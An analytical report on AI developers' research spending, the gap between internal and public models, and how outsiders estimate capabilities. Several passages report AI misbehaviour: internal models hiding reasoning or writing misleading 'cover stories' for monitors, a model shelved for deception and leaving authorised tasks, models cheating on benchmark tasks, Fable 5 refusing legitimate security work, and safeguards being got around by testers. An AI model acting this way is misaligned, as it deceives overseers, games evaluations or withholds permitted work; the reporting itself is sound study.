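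OpenAI's product cuts look most like an investment in future sales, since it dropped an expensive consumer app to focus on customers who pay by use. Rivalry fits almost as well, because Anthropic was far ahead with those customers at the start of 2026. The cuts are weaker evidence of a strategic aim, although coding agents also help OpenAI's own researchers.

SpaceXAI's deal with Anthropic is harder to reconcile with a strategic aim. A developer that expected the best model to bring decisive power would not rent a direct competitor chips that it could use itself. It would do so if it cared more about the rental income, or if it did not expect to build the best model even with those chips.

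The record on research spending is more mixed. The next table compares research compute with revenue. OpenAI's 2025 figure includes only payments to Microsoft, and Anthropic's figures are minimums. Epoch AI supplies the numbers for the two Chinese companies.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Research compute | Research compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $6.78 |
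| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $2.68 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | About $5 billion | $1.35 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $10.59 billion | $0.81 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $1.20 billion | $1.03 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $5.93 billion | $0.36 |

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, research compute grew at a slower rate than revenue, as it would if they were investing in future sales. Anthropic's revenue rose by $15.1 billion between the two half-years, and its research compute rose by at least $4.7 billion, or 31 percent of that increase. OpenAI's revenue rose by $9.4 billion in 2025, while its whole research and development budget rose by $11.4 billion. That pattern fits a strategic aim or fear of rivals better than investment in future sales. But OpenAI may just have been at an earlier stage, since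 Anthropic's research compute was still larger than its revenue in early 2025.

Anthropic has also passed up sales. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers and had more demand than it could meet, but it put about two thirds of its compute into research and internal use. Some of that compute may have been unsuitable for customers, and extra customers might have paid less. Still, a company that wanted the largest possible profit in 2026 would have moved some of it to serving customers.

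A developer investing in future sales could make the same choice, because a model earns money for only a few months before competitors match it. The shift in business spending towards OpenAI during 2026 shows how quickly customers can leave. A developer that paused research to sell more of its current model could lose those sales within the year. It is therefore hard to tell whether a developer funds research to beat its rivals or to protect future sales. Anthropic combined the two motives when it told investors that it must automate research to keep up with rivals.

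Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's spending reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter, and OpenAI planned about $50 billion for 2026. If rivalry were the main cause of this growth, the two budgets should move together, and they are getting closer. But both companies also face the same surge in demand, which would raise their spending even if neither paid attention to the other.

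A long slowdown in sales would be a better test of whether a developer does research for future sales or for a strategic aim. A developer focused on future sales would probably cut research, while one with a strategic aim would probably use the idle chips for research and ask investors or a government to pay. Anthropic came close to the strategic pattern when its revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third and its compute spending grew faster than its revenue. But the company buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds supply, so much of the extra spending may have been for customers.

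Anthropic's founders could keep spending on research even if shareholders objected. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share that the founders control carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under these rules, Anthropic can put other goals ahead of profit, but so far its customers have paid for most of the research, and it has not had to choose between profit and those goals.

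### A developer without products

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a developer that put research first. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with the stated plan of selling nothing until it had built its only product, a safe superintelligence. By spring 2025 investors had put in about $3 billion, most recently at a valuation of $32 billion.

Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that Safe Superintelligence's money goes further than it seems, because larger rivals spend much of theirs on inference, sales staff and product features. Anthropic's accounts support only part of his argument. About a third of its compute goes to customers and free users, but the rest cost at least $5.93 billion in six months, about twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in its first year. Most research money goes to experiments,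 so a company that small has to choose its experiments very well.

Safe Superintelligence's refusal to sell anything is consistent with a strategic or scientific aim. Its investors may be seeking profit instead, since a company that built superintelligence could presumably sell it for an enormous sum. Sutskever has said the company might change its plan if the work takes much longer than expected, or if people would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. Until it has something to sell, the company depends on investors to fund each new round of experiments, and they have no sales figures to help them judge whether the research is working.

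## Why public products differ from the models developers hold

Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so the public can't use any of its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models, but they often have a better one than any they sell. The release gap is the difference, in time or ability, between a developer's best model and its best public one. The wider the gap, the less people can learn about a developer's real abilities from its public chatbot.

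Buck describes two early cases in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety research group Redwood Research. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, grew out of a project called Q* that existed by November 2023, ten months before o1's public release.

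| Model | Start | End | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Q* exists, November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | Release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, 28 September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

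The rows are only roughly comparable because their gaps are counted from different starting points. GPT-4's gap is counted from the end of pretraining, and Mythos Preview's would be longer if counted the same way. In the last two rows, the public got only a successor to the model.

### Time for testing

Before selling a newly pretrained model, a developer has to train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and then test it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. That accounts for nearly all of the seven-month gap between pretraining and release.

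Developers now try to release models faster. Natural 20's *Claude Mythos*, a newsletter article, reports that when OpenAI finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud in March 2026, Altman told staff to expect it "in a few weeks". Developers also do some of their testing while their own staff are already using the model. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version would damage its internal systems, then gave staff access. It published the results of its full tests six weeks later.

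Developers sometimes hold back a model because it fails safety tests. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) adds that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision was expensive for a company competing hard for business customers, so it is fairly good evidence that safety test results can lead a company to change its sales plan.

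Governments have also become involved in testing. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners.

### Large models cost more to run

Anthropic says it charged its partners $25 per million tokens that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million that it wrote. A programmer whose agents read 10 million tokens and write 1 million in a day would have paid $375, compared with $150 at the later price of Fable 5. The $20 from a monthly subscription would have bought 160,000 tokens of Mythos Preview's output.

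Prices include a profit, so they overstate the cost of inference, and some businesses would have paid $375 a day. Cost is therefore a weak explanation for not offering a model to any customer. It better explains which models free users get, because a developer with a billion users, most of whom pay nothing, can't run its largest model for all of them.

Developers can distill a large model into a smaller, cheaper one and sell only the smaller one. This saves them money on inference, and rivals can copy only the weaker model. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected developers to do this. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a product was distilled from a larger model. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the size or design of either model.

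A smaller model lacks some of the larger one's abilities, and clever prompting won't supply them. Safeguards leave the abilities in place and try to block their use, so anyone who gets past the safeguards can use abilities the developer meant to withhold from the public. Amazon researchers reportedly did this on a small scale when they got around Fable 5's safeguards in June.

### Fear of misuse, and what happened to Mythos

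Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 mainly because of the danger of misuse, since the model could write working exploits for the flaws it found. Anthropic's policy of tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities did not require it to withhold the model, according to the system card.

Anthropic published the model's test scores anyway. In *System Card*, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, be7a listed them alongside the scores of public models.

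| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6, the best public Claude | Best public rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 (GPT-5.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 (GPT-5.4) |
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad mathematics) | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 (GPT-5.4) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

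A large gap between a company's best model and its products does not always leave the public without the capability. In software repair, Mythos Preview was 24 points ahead of the best model Anthropic sold and 20 points ahead of the best model sold by any other company. In olympiad mathematics, it was 55 points ahead of Anthropic's products, but customers could get nearly the same ability from OpenAI.

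At launch, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools, so at most about one in a thousand had them after the expansion. Anthropic also said it knew of no developer that yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

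A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to trusted partners. Anthropic could not reliably tell defenders from attackers, so it blocked more than it needed to. Its head of product management for research told Axios that Fable 5 might turn away some legitimate security work. Critics complained that it refused too much, and the company tried to fix this in updated versions in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

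According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the government's shutdown of both versions in June was temporary, and on 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. So for most of the second half of 2026, a programmer or accountant could use roughly the best model Anthropic had released to anyone, while a security researcher outside the programme could not. OpenAI adopted a similar split in September, when it initially limited the strongest cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to trusted testers.

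Holding back a dangerous model helps only until someone else releases a comparable one. In April, Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Less than three months later, a source told Axios that GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like". OpenAI also limited access to that model at first, so defenders gained some time, but much less than Anthropic had predicted.

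A more cynical explanation for the restrictions is marketing, but marketing alone is unlikely to explain a restriction that lasted two months. *Release tension*, an article from April 2026, calls exclusivity "a powerful marketing tool". JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list of invited companies, and the board of an Asian lender soon asked its chief executive how to join. The publicity was surely useful to Anthropic, but the company could have sold the model to far more customers than it did, and it gave much of the usage away.

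### Fear of copying

Withholding a model keeps rivals from distilling it or using it to speed up their own research. Competitive advantage was the most common reason interviewees gave Field and colleagues for keeping research-capable models private, coming up in 12 of 25 interviews.

Developers can reduce the risk without withholding the model entirely. Buck notes that they increasingly sell finished tools, such as agents that write research reports, whose users may see little of what the model is doing. This gives a rival less material to train on. Buck expects the trend to continue because such products have higher profit margins.

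Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security, since spies could steal a model even before its release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. Postponing pretraining delays the developer's best model as well as the public one, so it does not widen the release gap.

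### Spending far more on one problem

Some of the apparent gap between public products and the models developers hold comes from how much computing a developer puts into one question. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on its research into a single signature scheme, HAWK. A subscriber paying $20 a month would take more than 400 years to spend that much.

Extra computing can be used to let a model think for longer, or to run many copies and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in only 1 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

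chance = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

A model that solves a problem in 1 of every 100 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once in 300. At $5 per attempt, the developer would spend $1,500, which is little for a research project but far too much for a chat. Someone who asked the public version once would have a 99 percent chance of seeing it fail and might conclude that it couldn't solve the problem.

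Making many attempts and keeping the best, like the long-shot searches that Generous and colleagues propose, works only if answers can be checked quickly. Nobody can quickly check 300 business strategies, so the gap between a public product and what its developer can do may be much larger in mathematics and hacking than in giving advice. A customer with enough money could close this part of the gap by paying for the extra attempts, provided the developer sells access to the same model.

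### Pressures to release sooner

A model that a developer withholds loses commercial value as rivals catch up. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei has an interest in describing this as a sacrifice, but the estimate is plausible. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. On 22 September, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

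Developers also need revenue to attract investment. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies have to raise about $20 billion a year, and that investors want to see revenue grow. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's prospectus says that a continuous, overlapping series of releases is essential to staying at the frontier. Fable 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

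The wish to show results has a more limited effect, because publishing results informs the public about a model's abilities without giving customers the model. Anthropic published the scores of Mythos Preview, and later a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an unreleased model, when few people could use those abilities.

### What researchers expected in 2025

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. They asked whether developers would sell a model that could contribute meaningfully to building frontier AI. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected developers to keep such a model internal, 20 percent expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

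| Reason for keeping the model internal | Interviews | Reason for releasing it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | 12 | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and the spread of capabilities | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Value of customers' expertise | 4 |
| | | Difficulty of keeping secrets | 3 |

The argument about computing power is that research is an unusually valuable use for a model. One interviewee guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, so a developer would gain more by using its chips for its own research. A researcher at a leading company replied that developers know much less than their customers about every field except AI, and have a strong incentive to sell to them.

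The sample was small and not random. Of 182 people invited, 25 agreed, and ten of those came through recommendations and professional contacts. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the answers into categories. The results are useful as a list of arguments, but the exact percentages mean little.

So far, the minority of interviewees who expected public release have been closer to right. Public models write most of the code at some leading companies, which is surely a meaningful contribution to frontier AI. Several interviewees also expected the US government to force companies to share their models, but in 2026 it restricted access instead. The majority's prediction that companies would keep their models private may still come true for stronger models, because the study set a low bar for research ability. An AI that could run a research programme by itself would be much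 more valuable to keep.

### Unreleased models in late 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that both companies had models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the companies were struggling to make these models safe enough for the public. Some researchers wanted to deploy future frontier models only internally, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources also described internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them, which would make any test harder to trust.

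Anthropic did not deny the problem, and its spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. On 30 November Amodei confirmed part of the report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back the full internal deployment of one. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the releases will wait until the company is better at detecting and preventing misuse.

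Anthropic therefore very likely holds at least one model stronger than those it sells. How much stronger is unclear, because Axios gave no scores and its sources were worried enough to talk to a reporter. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are firmer evidence of a large gap, but only in mathematics, where a developer can get a lot out of a model by spending heavily on one problem.

### How much an insider knows

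Buck estimated how useful a frontier AI company's private information is to someone trying to make AI go well. His median guess was that taking a job there, with access to that information, is as useful as knowing now everything an outsider like him will know in about 2.5 months. Company staff he asked gave similar answers, but he did not run a proper survey.

Buck thought the most useful private information concerned safety work, such as how companies train a model's character and handle misbehaviour. He ranked knowledge of model capabilities second, because competition made companies release models soon after testing them. Even with Mythos Preview, outsiders learned the scores within weeks of its internal deployment. He ranked private algorithms last, partly because open-weight models reveal much of how developers train. Buck is also unusually well connected, so an ordinary reader would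 learn much more from the same job.

The estimate dates from before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and it is probably too low for late 2026, at least where capabilities are concerned. Anthropic has since paused general releases, and a month now contains more progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. At that pace, 2.5 months bring as much progress as five months did before. On the other hand, METR published its estimate a week after it finished its work, so outsiders learned of the acceleration fairly quickly. (Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.)

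Buck expected the insider's advantage to shrink at first, then grow once a company was far enough ahead that it didn't need to release its best models. No company seems to have such a lead yet. The gap between public products and the models developers hold instead widened in late 2026 because developers did not trust their safeguards. Competition makes this problem costly but can't solve it.

### Would a waiting period change the gap?

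In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law make developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own new frontier models. In both versions, safety research could start at once.

The effect on research depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose that research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the previous one. Work continues during the wait, only more slowly, so a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

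delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

as long as the project takes longer than the wait.

| Speed-up from the new model (s) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

If each new model helps only a little more than the last, the rule delays developers by about two weeks. If models start to speed up research dramatically, the delay approaches the full waiting period. So the rule would slow development most in the situation Amodei fears, although a delay of two or three months per model would not stop it.

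The wait restricts what a developer may do with a model internally, so it could make early release more attractive. A developer that can't use a model for research benefits from it only by serving customers. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard that goes further. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard reasons that the frontier would then stop advancing and no company could become far more powerful than the rest. But a company would have little reason to release a model that its rivals could use for research and it could not.

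Amodei's version has a weaker form of the same problem. It would bind only American developers, so a Chinese company could start learning from a newly released American model while the American developer was still waiting. That gives the developer a reason to hold the model back until the wait is over. The mandatory outside testing and the power to block unsafe releases that he also wants would lengthen the gap further.

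The rule would be hard to enforce as well. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic is known to check its 14-day wait, and that the company decides what counts as safety work. A developer could also release a series of small improvements, none "much more capable" than the one before. The evaluators Amodei wants to place inside companies could catch some of this.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would probably do little to bring the best models to the public sooner. But it could slow the growth of the capability gap between internal and public models, because a developer's internal models would improve more slowly while its safety staff worked on existing ones.

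## Judging a developer's real capabilities from outside

Even with a waiting period like Amodei's, outsiders would have to guess how far a company's best model is ahead of the ones it sells. Investors, rival companies and foreign governments base such guesses on popular products, test scores, scientific results, chip counts and official testers' reports. Any of these can make a developer look stronger or weaker than it is.

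### Popularity, and Google after ChatGPT

The number of people who use a chatbot depends partly on the model, but also on the price, the brand and the design of the app. Making a model pleasant to talk to takes its own training and testing, and a laboratory that is good at research can be slow at this work. Free users may also get a smaller model than programmers do because it costs less to run, so someone who judges OpenAI by the free version of ChatGPT may underestimate what it can build.

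Google suffered from this kind of judgement after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months, while Google had no chatbot to offer, and many commentators concluded that Google had fallen far behind in AI. In February 2023, a promotion for its new chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

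Google's research was much stronger than its products. Its researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, and the company had a conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021. In October 2022 its Flan-PaLM model scored 75 percent on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 70 percent for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Google had held back its chatbots partly because it feared that wrong or offensive answers would damage its reputation. Bard at first ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA.

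When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI was ahead of Google for a reason the public couldn't see. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in March 2023, so staff already had it. GPT-4 scored 86 percent on MMLU, and Google didn't report a comparable score until December 2023. People who inferred from ChatGPT's popularity that OpenAI had the better model were right, but mostly by luck, because the model they were using was no better than Google's on that test.

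### What a test score measures

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right under the tester's conditions. METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of AI progress, expresses such results in hours of human work. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

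The best models are hard to place on this scale because they solve nearly everything in the test. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. As of its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR staff describe these abilities as increasingly hard to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

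Scores can also be too high. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the model had cheated. Developers can tune a model for a particular test. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on Chatbot Arena, but the version on the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked around 32nd when the site tested it.

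Distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model, gives a developer's customers a better model. Moonshot probably did this with Claude for Kimi K3. But the resulting model's benchmark scores overstate how far the developer could advance without a leader to learn from.

A model with top benchmark scores may still fall short at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its benchmark index.

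### GPT-5 and the model OpenAI held back

Developers sometimes publish scores for a model that the public can't use, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. These scores are the most direct public evidence of a release gap, but the developer chooses the tests and settings, and nobody else can repeat the measurement until the model is released.

In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its unreleased o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. Epoch AI, which makes the test, measured about 10 percent for the version OpenAI released the following April. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, so its score was a fair guide to the laboratory's capabilities but a poor guide to the product customers would get.

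OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and concluded that progress had stalled. On launch day, the software that chose between a fast model and a slower, more careful one failed, and Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

Less than three weeks before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for months. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing power to offer them.

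The public evidence did not show a stall either. According to Lee, OpenAI's o1 could do 40-minute tasks on METR's scale in December 2024, and GPT-5 could do 3-hour tasks eight months later. That is 2.2 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. GPT-5 fell short of people's expectations, but those had little to do with the measured trend.

The olympiad result covered only one kind of problem, so it did not prove that OpenAI had a hidden model far ahead in everything. The gap in mathematics lasted nine months at most, since by April 2026 anyone could use GPT-5.4, which scored 95 percent on that year's US olympiad.

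### Scientific results

A new proof or a broken cipher shows what a model can do with a large budget, often with an expert's help, in a field where people can check the answer. Outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed first. They may also assume that a model that proves famous theorems has good judgement in general. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

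A lack of published results is weak evidence that a developer has fallen behind, because developers don't publish everything they find. Alpöge reportedly held back results on the Poincaré conjecture similar to OpenAI's. Someone who counted only publications would have thought OpenAI was alone in the lead.

### Compute, and DeepSeek in January 2025

Compute limits how large a model a developer can train and how many experiments it can run. Outsiders can roughly estimate a developer's compute from chip sales and data centres. Even an exact number would not show how many chips go to research or how well the researchers use them. Meta had far more chips than most rivals when it released Llama 4, but the model was widely considered a disappointment.

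Conversely, a small reported budget can make a developer look brilliant. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost about $5.6 million. Together, these led investors to worry that frontier AI would need far fewer chips than expected. On 27 January Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

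Both parts of the inference were weak. DeepSeek had said that its cost figure left out earlier research and experiments. If its final runs used a tenth of its research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, the total would have been nearly $60 million, although a follower may need fewer experiments. The app's popularity mostly showed that people like a good free chatbot. R1 matched the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI had already published scores for o3, which was stronger. Investors who compared R1 only with public products therefore thought DeepSeek was closer to the frontier than it was.

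Investors who sold Nvidia shares were right that a Chinese company could follow within months, which some American commentators had doubted. But cheaper training did not reduce demand for chips, because developers used the savings to train more ambitious models and serve more users. By July Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before its shares fell.

### From months to ability

Outsiders who can guess the length of a release gap can turn it into a rough estimate of the difference in ability. Suppose ability doubles every *d* months and a developer's best model is *L* months ahead of its public one. There are *L*/*d* doublings in that time, so the best model is ahead by a factor of

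gap = 2^(L/d)

METR's original plot, from March 2025, showed the length of task that models could handle doubling about every seven months. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is closer to four months. With *d* = 4, a gap of 2.5 months (Buck's estimate of what an insider's knowledge is worth) multiplies task length by about 1.5, and a gap of 10 months, the time between the first reports of Q* and the release of o1, multiplies it by 5.7. If the public model could do 12-hour tasks, the internal one could do tasks of about 18 hours in the first case and 68 in the second.

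Metavert gives a more exact figure of 129 days, implied by METR's data as of October 2026 on models released since 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

| Doubling time | Factor for a 2.5-month gap | Factor for a 10-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 158 days (top of METR's range) | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 129 days (METR's central estimate) | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 104 days (bottom of METR's range) | 1.7 | 7.6 |
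| 68 days (central estimate, 1.9 times faster) | 2.2 | 22 |

The last row allows for the recent acceleration at Anthropic. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that an index of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The writer Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five points on a similar index. If the rule holds for Anthropic's index, the doubling time shrinks by a factor of 1.9. The adjustment is rough because the 129-day figure is an average over many companies and already includes some of the acceleration.

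The doubling time hardly affects an estimate of a developer's internal capabilities when the gap between its public and internal models is short, but it matters a lot when the gap is long. But it is calculated from public models, which are the least reliable guide to internal ones when the gap is long. Thezvi writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the underlying rate had not changed, but that argument fails once the internal models are included.

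METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The formula works the same either way, but the cause affects how long such a short doubling time could last.

The formula also treats ability as one quantity. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much as programming and mathematics. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with records of real work inside two developers. At an 80 percent success rate, agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, respectively 41 and 33 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. If the ratio between benchmark and real task lengths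 were constant, it would cancel out of the formula, because it would shrink the public and internal models' task lengths equally. But Naam thinks the ratio is growing, in which case ability at real work doubles more slowly than the benchmark trend implies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a check on this. In March, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they completed 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The tasks were twice as long and the success rate was higher, so task length doubled in under seven months if the two sets of tasks were otherwise similar. With a doubling time of seven months, a 10-month gap would be a factor of 2.7, about half of METR's central estimate.

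Progress inside OpenAI is also uneven. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of attempts to write code for running models. A single factor can't describe a model's lead when that lead is much larger at some jobs than at others.

Comparing a single pair of models is also not a reliable test of the formula. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, that is about 16 months of progress, longer than any release gap outsiders are likely to estimate.

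Finally, the formula compares models that get the same amount of computing per task, but developers give their own staff much more. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth. A ChatGPT subscriber pays about 67 cents a day, though they can use more than 67 cents' worth.

### What independent testers see

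Government institutes can measure things that customers can't, as AISI did when it tested OpenAI's models with the safeguards off. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also given AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

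These tests mostly cover dangerous skills, so they are a poor guide to whether a model can do an accountant's job or choose a good research project. A model may fail only because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. Tests that leave out human defenders, as AISI's did, may overstate the danger when a model succeeds. The results also tend to come late for outsiders trying to judge what a laboratory can do. AISI published its results about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

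Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

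The report is little help in judging which company is ahead, because METR tried not to invite comparisons of capability or safety. Participation was voluntary, and a company could withdraw without any announcement. Companies could also redact private information, and METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that needing good relationships with the companies influenced some of these choices.

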